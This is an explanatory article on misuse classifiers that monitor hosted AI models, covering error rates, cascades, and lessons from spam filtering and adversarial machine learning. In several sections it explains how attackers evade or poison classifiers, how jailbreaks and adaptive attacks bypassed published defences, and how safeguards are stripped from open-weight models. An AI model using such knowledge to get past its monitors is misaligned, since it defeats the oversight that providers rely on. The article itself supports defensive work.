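# AI classifiers that detect misuse of AI systems, and the lessons of adversarial machine learning

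## What a misuse classifier does and how its errors are counted

A misuse classifier is a machine-learning model used to detect when someone is using another AI system in a way that breaks its owner's rules. The owner, or provider, is usually a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that runs a large language model on its own servers and gives customers, both people and businesses, access to it over the internet. Every request and answer passes through those servers, so the provider can use a classifier to check for misuse, such as a customer seeking help with a nerve agent or with breaking into a hospital's network. Engineers also call the classifier a monitor.

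Email companies have used learned filters against spam for more than two decades, and spammers have kept rewording their messages to get through. Adversarial machine learning, the study of learned systems whose inputs or training data come from someone trying to make them fail, developed around contests like this. Misuse classifiers face the same problem. And even if nobody tried to evade them, serious misuse is so rare that a very accurate classifier would still raise mostly false alarms.

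Providers also train the main model to decline harmful requests. This training changes the weights of the model that writes the answers, so the same model also decides whether to comply. A classifier is a separate model with one job, and the provider can retrain it or make it stricter without changing the model that customers talk to. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as versions of Claude, each instructed or further trained to detect one type of violation, with several running at once. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, lists trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection as three layers of one defence. In Astra's system card (the document a company publishes on a model's abilities and risks), OpenAI adds that it trains the biology refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate"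 them, in the hope that a prompt that gets past one layer will not automatically get past the next.

### Where a monitor can sit

The earliest check is by an input classifier, which reads the customer's request before the main model answers. This saves the computation needed to write an answer that nobody should see, but the classifier has to predict what that answer would contain. An output classifier reads the answer itself. It can run while the main model is still writing and stop the reply partway, though the customer may have already read the beginning.

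Some answers look harmless unless they are read with the question that prompted them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced Anthropic's separate input and output checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together as the answer appears. People Anthropic paid to attack the system found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as with the separate checks, but the new classifier used roughly 50% more computation.

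A fourth place for a classifier is inside the guarded model. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A small classifier called a probe can read these with almost no extra computation, since the main model has already produced them. OpenAI introduced such classifiers in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), when the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the customer's screen while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it resume. OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

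All of these work during the conversation. A provider can also review stored logs afterwards, when it has time to use larger models and compare many conversations from one account. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse across an account, such as an automated influence campaign whose messages would each look ordinary on their own. Log review comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it may stop later ones.

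### What can follow a flag

When a classifier flags possible misuse, the mildest response is to add instructions to the main model's prompt that steer the reply away from, for example, working malware. Anthropic can do this, and the customer may never notice. The provider can also block the answer or use a fallback, which hands the request to a weaker model. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5 model and passes most blocked requests to one of its less capable Opus models.

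Other responses apply to the user's account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, limits on access and termination, with a right of appeal. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI may also take intermediate steps. It may monitor an account more closely, apply a stricter blocking rule to it, or ask the customer to apply for a programme that gives wider access to people who pass an identity check.

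A person usually reviews a case before a company takes the most serious steps. Under OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers read activity flagged for threats of violence, along with the surrounding conversation and the account's history. They then dismiss the case, ban the user or send the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It involves people because automated systems can pick up a signal of concern without capturing intent. For Bedrock, the service through which Amazon offers many companies' models, AWS promises in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that no person reads customers' inputs or the models' outputs, which protects privacy but leaves every judgement of context to software.

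### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A misuse classifier gives a conversation a score, typically between 0 and 1, that rises with how harmful the text appears. The provider picks a threshold and acts on conversations that score above it. The classifier makes an error when a harmless conversation scores above the threshold (a false positive) or a harmful one scores below it (a false negative, or miss).

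Four quantities describe how often this happens:

- The detection rate, D, is the share of truly harmful cases that the classifier flags. Machine-learning papers call it recall.
- The false-positive rate, F, is the share of harmless cases that it flags.
- The base rate, b, is the share of all traffic that is truly harmful.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right.

D and F depend on the classifier, the threshold and the kind of traffic. Lowering the threshold can only raise both, so a provider that wants fewer misses from the same classifier must accept more false alarms. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it made this trade deliberately, by setting its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on requests it knew were probably benign. It calls the requests blocked this way a safety margin, and made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

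In an outside test of two successive OpenAI models, catching more misuse came with more wrongful refusals, as it usually does. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, sent both models a mixture of harmful and benign biology requests with the models' safeguards on. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 99% of the benign ones. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%. Detection therefore rose by about 17 percentage points, while wrongful refusals rose from 1 in 100 benign requests to nearly 5 in 100. The test compared different models and also counted refusals by the models themselves, so it doesn't isolate the effect of moving one threshold.

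Reducing both false positives and misses requires a classifier whose scores separate harmful from harmless text more cleanly. From outside, it is hard to tell that improvement from a looser threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. It attributes the drop both to a boundary that lets more benign requests through and to a better ability to distinguish benign questions from dual-use ones, which can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful content, but it published no detection rates from before and after the change, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 85% reduction came with additional misses.

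### Why most flags are wrong when misuse is rare

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are truly harmful, and its classifier has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The classifier catches 90 of the harmful conversations, but it also flags about 10,000 of the other 9,999,900. Only 90 of the roughly 10,090 flags are correct, which is a precision of about 0.9%.

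The general formula follows from counting the two groups of flags:

precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless F is tinier still. In this example the provider would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 111,000 before even half of its flags were right. Changing the threshold helps less than one might expect. With invented but plausible rates for one classifier at three settings, the day's count looks like this:

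| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Low | 98% | 1% | 98 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

Going from the middle setting to the low one catches eight more harmful conversations but also flags 90,000 more harmless ones. At the high setting, the classifier misses thirty harmful conversations, and more than nine in ten of its flags are still wrong.

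In 2000, Stefan Axelsson argued that software for detecting network intruders needs a very low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), which recounts his argument, computer security still has no clear idea how low the false-alarm rate must be.

The usual way of reporting results helps to hide the problem. Researchers often test detectors on collections with a large share of harmful cases, then report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) had a respectable AUROC of 0.879. But with a threshold chosen to catch 80% of attacks, it gave 12 false alerts for every true one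 when attacks made up 2% of cases. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its precision fell to 0.4%, meaning that one alert in 250 was a real attack. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), which used language models to judge hidden intentions in other models' text, found the same collapse in precision even at a prevalence of 5%.

A classifier's false-positive rate depends on which harmless cases it is tested on. The detectors of hijacked agents flagged "hard negatives", harmless cases that resemble attacks, more often than ordinary ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) therefore measures false-positive rates separately for hard negatives, random long conversations and short prompts that tend to trigger classifiers. A single average also hides which users are wrongly flagged most often. A virologist or a security engineer will get many false flags while most people get none. Even if false flags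 fell at random on 0.1% of harmless conversations, a customer with a thousand such conversations a year would have a 63% chance of at least one.

### Adding a second stage

A provider can raise precision above 0.9% by checking the flags again. In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. If the second classifier keeps 95% of the harmful flags and 1% of the harmless ones, 85 or 86 of the 90 harmful conversations remain, along with 100 of the 10,000 harmless ones. Precision rises to about 46%, and the number of flagged conversations falls from 10,090 to roughly 185, which a small team could read in a day. Overall detection falls from 90% to 85.5%, because the second classifier drops some harmful conversations that the first one flagged and cannot recover any that it missed.

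The first stage can have a low threshold for flagging, because a flag at that point only causes the customer a short delay. Cunningham and colleagues built their system on this principle. When they ran it silently on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the first stage, a probe, sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The Gemini work describes a variant that sets two thresholds on the first classifier's score and sends only the cases between them to the more compute-intensive model.

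In the worked example of 10 million conversations, that 0.05% comes to 5,000 refusals a day. If only 100 conversations were truly harmful, at most 2% of those refusals could be right. The real base rate for weapons requests may be different. For comparison, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would contain output that breaks its harassment policy, and attempts to build weapons are presumably much rarer than harassment.

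Whether low precision is acceptable depends on what action follows a flag. If 98 of every 100 flags are wrong, switching to a fallback briefly annoys a small fraction of customers. Banning users on the same evidence would be indefensible, and reporting them to the police would be worse. More serious actions therefore come only after further stages, including human review.

The second-stage calculation also assumes that the 95% and 1% rates hold for conversations the first classifier has already flagged. That may be wrong, because a second classifier with similar training will tend to make mistakes on the same conversations. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 suggest how strong this tendency can be. On a deliberately hard set of cybersecurity cases, its monitors detected 74.9% at the prompt, 79.8% at the answer and 80.6% overall. If "overall" counts a case as caught when either check catches it,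 two independent checks would have reached about 95%, and the prompt check missed nearly everything that the answer check missed. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and ordinary text-reading classifiers rank attacks less similarly than two text-reading classifiers do, and that averaging a probe with a text-reading classifier worked better than using either alone.

Measured detection rates are harder to trust than measured false-positive rates. A provider can estimate the false-positive rate, F, fairly well by sampling its own flags and traffic, since nearly all of that traffic is harmless. It can measure the detection rate, D, only on harmful examples it has collected or invented, and that collection leaves out the misuse it never noticed. D can also fall on new data even when attackers don't adjust to the detector. A second detector of hijacked agents, with its threshold set to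 catch 80% of attacks, caught 68% on fresh test data. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and adjusts to it, can lower the rate further.

### Models that no provider watches

All of this assumes that the model runs on the provider's servers. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. A company that hosts such a model for others can still put classifiers around it, but nobody can make people use them on their own machines. Developers may release filters along with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that users can trivially switch these off. Thousands of modified models with their safeguards trained away are already in circulation.

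The developer also cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists some partial substitutes for monitoring: hidden marks that help trace a modified copy to its source, checks on publicly hosted versions, and inferences from the abuse that providers see on comparable closed models. These can reveal kinds of misuse, but not who is doing what with a given copy.

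The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards, and its concern is the few who are highly motivated. These users can also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. Those weaknesses would be harder to find by working on the closed models directly, where the provider can monitor them.

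## Spam filters and image recognition: where the adversarial comparison comes from

People studied filters to get past them long before language models existed, and the best-documented early case is spam. Programmers first tried to stop spam with hand-written rules, and simple rules worked surprisingly well. Paul Graham (2002) reported in *A Plan for Spam* that looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives. But the last few percent were hard to catch this way, and stricter rules blocked more real mail.

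So Graham turned to statistics. The new program counted how often each word occurred in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 real ones, and from these counts gave each word a probability that a message containing it was spam. For a new message, it took the fifteen words with probabilities furthest from 0.5 and combined them with Bayes' rule:

p₁p₂…p₁₅ / (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅))

Evidence adds up quickly under this formula. Two words with spam probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99 give a combined probability of 0.9997. With a threshold of 0.9, the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages in Graham's own mail and blocked no legitimate messages.

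Graham wrote that anyone proposing a filter has to say how well it would do "if the spammers knew exactly what you were doing". Graham's answer was that they would have to make their messages look like each recipient's ordinary mail, which is hard to do with a sales pitch. A year later spammers were trying to do this. *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) explained that they could add words typical of real mail or use fewer words typical of spam, and that most of their attempts backfired. "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 in Graham's filter, but "V1agra" had 0.9998, because almost nobody writes that in a real message. Graham expected spammers to succeed only by rewriting the whole message in neutral language, and thought their software couldn't do it: "It would take AI to do that." AI can now do this, and *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes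 it as crucial both to generating spam and to detecting it.

Some tricks that failed against one filter worked against others. Graham found in 2003 that spam sent as a picture was easy to catch, because the code that displayed the picture gave it away. But *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes a flood of image spam in 2006 and 2007. Filter makers responded by fingerprinting known spam images and using software to read the text in pictures. Spammers then distorted the pictures, and filter makers trained classifiers on visual features.

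### A game with costs

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modeled this contest as a mathematical game between a sender and a filter designer, each with costs and gains. Ordinary learning methods assume that the process producing the data does not respond to the classifier, and the game dropped that assumption. Biggio and Roli consider the paper the first work in adversarial machine learning.

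Let W(x, x′) be what the sender loses by altering a message x into x′, summed over the individual changes. Some changes cause a large loss because they spoil the sales pitch. Let G be what the sender gains when a spam message gets through instead of being blocked. The sender's best response to a known filter is to find the alteration that gets through with the smallest loss, and to use it if that loss is less than G. Otherwise the sender leaves the message alone.

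Take a toy filter with weights for three words: +4 for "refinance", +2 for "free" and −3 for "meeting". It adds up the weights of the words in a message and flags any total above 2. Each point doubles the odds that the message is spam, starting from even odds at zero, so the filter flags a message when the odds are better than 4 to 1. A mortgage spammer has written a message containing "refinance" and "free". Adding "meeting" costs the spammer 1, dropping "free" costs 2, and dropping "refinance" costs 6 because refinancing is the product. Getting through is worth 5. These are the five cheapest options:

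| Alteration | Total | Gets through? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | No | 0 |
| Add "meeting" | 3 | No | 1 |
| Drop "free" | 4 | No | 2 |
| Add "meeting" and drop "free" | 1 | Yes | 3 |
| Drop "refinance" | 2 | Yes | 6 |

The spammer loses 3 by adding "meeting" and dropping "free", but gains 5 when the message gets through. If getting through were worth only 2, no successful alteration would be worthwhile, so the filter would be effective even though it could still be fooled.

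Now the designer responds. The designer knows the costs too, so for any message that arrives, the designer can work out which original messages a spammer would have turned into it, and add up their probabilities:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would send as x′

Suppose a month's mail originally included 640 spam messages with "refinance" and "free", 20 with "refinance" and "meeting", and 10 real messages of each kind. (This example ignores all other combinations.) The odds that a message with "refinance" and "meeting" was spam were then 2 to 1, too low to flag. Once spammers replace "free" with "meeting" in the 640 messages, the odds rise to 66 to 1, and the designer should flag messages with that pair. Messages with "refinance" and "free" now come only from real senders, so the designer should let them through.

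But then the spammer's original message gets through unaltered. The spammer goes back to sending it, the designer has to change the filter back, and so on. Dalvi and colleagues found a similar cycle in their experiments. When they let both sides keep adapting, in a version where the spammer could only add words, the filter's performance alternated between two values.

Their single-round results were more encouraging for the designer. The tests used 481 spam messages and 2,412 real ones from a linguistics mailing list. A standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the sender could add up to twenty words to each message, the standard filter missed all 481. A filter designed to account for those additions missed 93, and false positives fell from 2 to none. When the sender could only swap words for synonyms, the standard filter missed 408 and the redesigned one missed 164.

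These figures depend on both players knowing each other's costs and the sender knowing the filter exactly, which Dalvi and colleagues admit is unlikely in practice. The sender also doesn't expect the designer to respond. Dalvi and colleagues proved that a stable pair of strategies, where neither side gains by changing alone, exists in a simplified game where each alteration either costs one unit or is impossible, but they left the general case open.

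### Kinds of attack, and what the attacker knows

The sender in this game changes only messages. An attacker might also corrupt the data from which the filter learns. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, made this the first division in their classification of attacks. They call an attack "causative" if it alters the training data, and "exploratory" if it leaves training alone and looks for the trained system's mistakes. They also separate "integrity" attacks, which get something harmful accepted, from "availability" attacks, which cause so many errors that the owner can no longer use the system. Applied to a misuse classifier, the categories look like this:

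| | Integrity: get misuse accepted | Availability: make the classifier unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Causative: attack the training data | Plant examples that teach the classifier to pass a harmful kind of request | Plant examples that make it block ordinary customers |
| Exploratory: attack the inputs | Find a harmful request that it passes | Find many harmless requests that it blocks |

Any of these attacks can be targeted at one particular case or indiscriminate, meaning any error serves the attacker's purpose. A jailbreak is an exploratory integrity attack.

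Causative attacks are most dangerous to a classifier that keeps learning from the traffic it handles. Barreno and colleagues calculated how many planted points an attacker would need against a very simple detector, which accepts anything within a fixed distance of the average of its past data and then retrains on what it accepted. To move the average by D times that distance, the attacker needs at least N(e^D − 1) points, where N is the number of data points the detector started with. With N = 1,000, that is about 1,700 points for D = 1 and 19,000 for D = 3. The calculation assumes that all the new data comes from the attacker, so the attack would presumably be harder on a busy service. A provider can avoid much of the danger by writing its own training examples, as Anthropic does.

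Exploratory attacks depend more on what the attacker knows. Biggio and Roli distinguish an attacker who knows everything about the system, one who knows its type but not its learned parameters, and one who can only send inputs and see the results. The second can train a similar classifier on similar data to practise on. Even the third knows what the classifier is for, and so has a fair idea of its training data, and learns a little more from each refusal. Barreno and colleagues pointed out that someone who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen attempts to work out where the classifier's boundary lies. They suggested watching for a sudden cluster of inputs close to that boundary, since it may come from someone probing the system.

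### Altered images and detectors that failed

Much of this work involved simple classifiers, and some researchers hoped that more complicated ones would be harder to fool. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector of malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their strongest attack worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They attributed this to the detector's complex, nonlinear mathematics, but Biggio and Roli recount that the attack didn't suit that type of classifier. Biggio's group designed an attack that did, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that such detectors were vulnerable.

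In the same year Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came across the problem from another direction. They wanted to understand what image-recognition networks had learned. For a picture x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network f give that label:

minimise the size of r, subject to f(x + r) = l

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues expected the pictures that fooled their networks to show obvious changes to the object or the background, but the changes were almost invisible. Random noise was far less effective. One network still classified handwritten digits correctly about half the time when noise had made them hardly readable, while much smaller, carefully chosen changes reduced its accuracy to zero. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. Many of them also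 fooled networks that Szegedy and colleagues had trained on entirely different pictures, so an attacker could develop them on one network and use them against another. The finding drew great interest in 2014, and researchers have been attacking, defending and trying to explain these networks ever since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent contribution.

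Since nobody could get networks to classify altered images correctly, some researchers built detectors to reject them, which is closer to what a misuse classifier does. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors. Six were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker unaware of them, and an attacker who targeted them could evade all ten. One detector caught 98.5% of altered images of digits when the attacker was unaware of it, but an attacker who targeted it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed on an undefended network. A later proof showed that, under certain conditions, detecting altered inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, which helps explain such failures.

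### Why a defence needs adaptive tests

The 98.5% figure was correct, but it measured how the detector handled attacks aimed at something else. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is fully specified and with knowledge of how it works. If the designer then changes the defence, the test has to start again.

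Random testing can miss failures that an attacker would find by deliberately searching for them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Reusing well-known attacks isn't enough either, because their inventors tuned them to earlier defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) therefore developed adaptive attacks, tailored to each of thirteen published defences. By 2025, researchers had used adaptive attacks to bypass more than 50 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025).

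That paper predicted that the same pattern was unlikely for language models, because attacking them takes so much time and computation that few outsiders would bother. Later that year, a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and against malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). The team bypassed all of them, with success rates above 90% for most, although the designers of most had reported rates near zero. The prediction may still be right about outsiders, because this team had the resources of three large laboratories and also ran a competition with more than 500 participants.

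With images, automated searches find better attacks than people do. Nasr and colleagues report that skilled people still find better attacks on language models. A serious test is therefore expensive, and its result depends on who takes part. They also gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much work each defence added. Their results are a good reason to distrust a reported success rate near zero, but a provider can't use them to estimate how many real customers would get through before it banned them.

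### Training on attacks

An obvious remedy is to train the classifier on the attacks that fool it. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early form of this by mixing a pool of altered images into the training data and continually replacing some of them with new ones. A small network trained this way misclassified fewer than 1.2% of ordinary test digits, compared with about 1.3% for the best alternative they cited. Because those digits were unaltered, the improvement didn't show that the network could withstand new attacks.

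Adversarial training, as researchers later formalised it, combines two searches. For each training image x with its true label y, an automated attacker looks for the altered image x′ that causes the largest error L, without changing x by more than a small amount ε. The designer then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce that error:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(x′), y), over all x′ within ε of x ]

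The limit ε matters because a slightly altered panda is still a panda, so the label y stays correct. Requests to a language model have no equivalent limit, because changing one word can make a harmless question harmful, while a harmful request can stay harmful after a complete rewrite. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that developers therefore train mainly against attacks they already know about. Three of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues bypassed relied on this kind of training. Rando and colleagues consider the problem largely unsolved after a decade, even for small changes to images.

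The word "adversarial" also has another meaning in machine learning. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, who had worked on the 2013 image study, and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks. One network, the generator G, turns random numbers z into fake samples, such as pictures of faces. A second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that a sample is real. They train together on opposite sides of one objective:

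min over G, max over D: average of log D(x) over real x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random z

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, each improving because the other does. Developers can train a misuse classifier on machine-generated attacks in much the same way, by rewarding an attacking model whenever the classifier misses an attack and then retraining the classifier on the attacks it missed.

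Someone who trains a generative adversarial network, however, usually wants the generator, while an AI provider wants the classifier. In the ideal outcome for such a network, the fakes are perfect and the discriminator can do no better than give every sample a 50% chance of being real. The provider also has to check the attacks it generates. A fake face only has to look real, but a reworded request for a weapon counts as an attack only if it would still get the attacker something useful. If the check is poor, the classifier learns to block harmless text. The classifier also trains only against the kinds of attack that the generator can produce.

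### What carries over to AI misuse

In most image experiments, the attacker can try as many variations as the computer has time for, and failures have no consequences. An AI provider can ban the customer. In terms of the game in Dalvi and colleagues, the threat of a ban reduces the attacker's utility from every attempt, including those that fail. The reduction is smaller if the customer can easily open another account, so an identity check makes bans more effective. The provider also has to be confident before it bans anyone, which is difficult if most of its flags are wrong.

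Some attackers have to succeed many times. Suppose a hacker needs help with ten harmful requests and the classifier has a 50% chance of catching each one. If the outcomes are independent, the hacker gets all ten past the classifier about once in a thousand tries. But they probably aren't independent, because a jailbreak that works on the first request may well work on the second, and a universal jailbreak would work on all ten. Repetition helps the provider most when the attacker has to find a new way past the classifier each time.

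Secrecy helps too, since the classifier runs on the provider's servers and customers never see its weights or threshold. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may keep some information secret, provided that the owner can easily replace the secret and attackers can't extract it by sending queries. A misuse classifier only partly meets these conditions, because retraining takes work and customers can learn something about the boundary from a visible refusal. They learn less from a review of stored logs, because they don't see the verdict at the time. Carlini and Wagner evaded the image detectors even without access to their parameters. Rando and colleagues add that secrecy prevents outsiders from testing a system properly, so a provider may think it is safer than it is.

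A provider can also update its classifier for every customer at once, so last week's jailbreak may stop working. This kind of updating was one of Graham's main hopes for learned spam filters, which "evolve with the spam". But as Biggio and Roli point out, such updates only react to attacks that someone has already noticed. The cycle in the spam game also shows the danger of updates that no longer catch old tricks.

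Reacting afterwards is good enough for spam because one missed message does almost no harm. Dalvi and colleagues set the penalty for blocking a real email at 10 to 1,000 times the penalty for missing a spam message. For weapons requests, a provider has reason to penalize misses more than wrongful blocks, as Anthropic did with its safety margin. The attackers' economics also differ. Graham observed that spammers are businesspeople who get at best 15 responses per million messages, so a filter that cuts their responses further may put them out of business. That reasoning should apply to people who use AI for mass fraud, but it applies much less to someone who needs only one good answer to a question about building a weapon.

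The comparison is weakest in what the classifier is supposed to detect. People recognise spam when they receive it, and anyone can see that the altered panda is a panda. Misuse often depends on the customer's intent, which the text may not show. Suppose 100 customers send exactly the same question about a weakness in a type of login page, and five are criminals. A classifier that reads only the question has to give all 100 the same score, so the provider can only block everyone or no one. Neither more training data nor adversarial training would help, because the criminals haven't disguised anything.

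Rando and colleagues note that even where intent is clear, "harmful" has no formal definition, and people without expertise struggle to judge whether, for example, bomb-making instructions would work. They also discuss an argument that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because an image classifier has to give the right answer for every picture, while a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, including answers to a series of innocent-looking questions. The argument seems strongest for detailed weapons instructions, which few customers have a legitimate reason to request. It is much weaker in cybersecurity, where defenders and criminals routinely ask for the same things.

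Spam filters used more than the text of a message. Graham's filter also learned from the headers, which include the sender's address and the servers that relayed the mail. An AI provider's closest equivalent is its knowledge of the account, including who opened it, how they pay, and what else they have asked.

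## Two proposals for watching the customers of AI services, 2020 and 2024

Two years before ChatGPT, researchers at the University of Cambridge proposed that AI providers use what they already knew about their customers' accounts to look for misuse. AI services did narrower jobs then. A customer sent Amazon, Microsoft or Google a photograph, a recording or some text, and a ready-made model returned a list of faces, a transcript or a translation. Anyone could sign up in a few clicks, and the provider usually didn't know what the customer was building. Javadi, Cloete and colleagues pointed out in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020) that one customer might use an object-recognition service to run a warehouse while another used it for video surveillance.

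Providers had taken a few simple precautions. Google did not sell facial recognition as a service. Microsoft limited how fast customers could send requests to its face service, and Amazon's service detected at most 100 faces in one image. Javadi and colleagues wanted a more general system that would analyze how each customer used a service and pick out cases for people to investigate.

### From billing records to alerts

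Their design starts with an operational monitor, which records each transaction. Providers already had much of this because they charged by the request or image. A component called the audit informer uses these records to calculate whatever else the analysis needs, such as a customer's usual number of requests per hour. It passes the results to a misuse detector, which checks them against indicators and raises an alert. Javadi and colleagues expected an alert to justify a closer look at a customer but rarely to prove misuse.

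The records differ in how much they reveal. Metadata, such as the time of a request, its size and the internet address it came from, is cheap to keep and contains no pictures. The request and the answer contain the customer's actual images and the model's results. Processing them also creates by-products, such as a face encoding, a list of numbers that represents one face. For face and object recognition, Javadi and colleagues suggested these indicators:

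| Indicator | What it may point to | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A high rate of face-recognition requests | Surveillance of a population | Metadata |
| Many faces in one image or video | Surveillance of a population | Answers |
| Many different faces over time | Surveillance of a population | Face encodings or images |
| Many attempts to identify one person | Tracking of that person | Stored requests and answers |
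| Certain objects, such as placards | Screening of protests | Answers from object recognition |

The request rate is the easiest to measure but also the crudest. An office door and a street camera might each send 10,000 faces a day, but the door's images come from the same few hundred employees and the street camera's come from thousands of strangers. Counting different faces would tell the two apart. Javadi explained how to do this in a talk that summer, *Usage Pattern Monitoring for the misuse of 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020). Encodings of the same face lie close together, so the provider can group them and count the groups.

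The talk also listed a lack of real-world data among the main obstacles. The Cambridge group could not estimate a detection rate because it had no known cases of misuse, or a false-positive rate because it had no real customer traffic.

Monitoring also faced legal obstacles. Under the European Union's data-protection law, a provider that analysed customers' images for signs of misuse would probably need the explicit consent of the people in them, but it could hardly find out who those people were without analysing the images. European law also protected companies from liability for illegal material they stored passively and didn't know about. A provider that looked for such material might lose this protection, so Javadi and colleagues thought some providers would prefer to "play dumb".

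### Known traits and unusual use

Every indicator in the table requires someone to have foreseen the misuse. *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, a 2021 follow-up by Javadi, Norval and colleagues from the same group, calls this approach trait-based analysis. The alternative, discovery-based analysis, looks for unusual use without a description of the misuse. A provider can compare a customer's use with its own past use or with that of other customers. For example, a retailer that had only ever sorted product photos would stand out if it suddenly started matching faces. Javadi and colleagues grouped customers by their patterns of use and found that this could reveal both common behaviour and outliers.

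An outlier may be innocent, since a retailer that launches a new product can change its usage just as suddenly. Comparing customers with each other also assumes that most of them behave properly. If many customers do the same harmful thing, it becomes part of the normal pattern. A detector that keeps updating its model of normal use is also vulnerable to the causative attacks that Barreno and colleagues described, in which an attacker gradually shifts the detector's training data.

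The 2020 paper gives little attention to customers who try to avoid detection. The follow-up adds circumvention to its list of design considerations, under robustness, but the problem matters more than one entry in a list suggests. A customer who knows the limit on requests can stay below it. Discovery-based analysis is probably harder to evade, because a customer can't see what other customers are doing and so doesn't know what would look unusual.

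Anthropic has used both approaches. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes metrics on customers who break the company's rules, thresholds that trigger automatic action or a review, and a team that audits the classifiers. Anthropic also built a system to discover misuse by grouping similar conversations. *Clio* (2024) reports that this system revealed coordinated abuse that no single conversation would have shown. A few authorised employees reviewed the suspicious groups of conversations, and Anthropic removed the accounts involved, including some that were reselling access to its models.

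### Catching people without a robust model

A provider can also have people check randomly chosen cases. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) recommends this because it gives a probable upper limit on how common attacks are. If reviewers read 3,000 random conversations and find no misuse, the provider can be 95% confident that misuse makes up less than 0.1% of its traffic, assuming the reviewers would have recognised it. To be equally confident that misuse is rarer than 1 in 100,000, they would have to read about 300,000. To find the rarest and most serious misuse, reviewers therefore need a way to choose which conversations to read.

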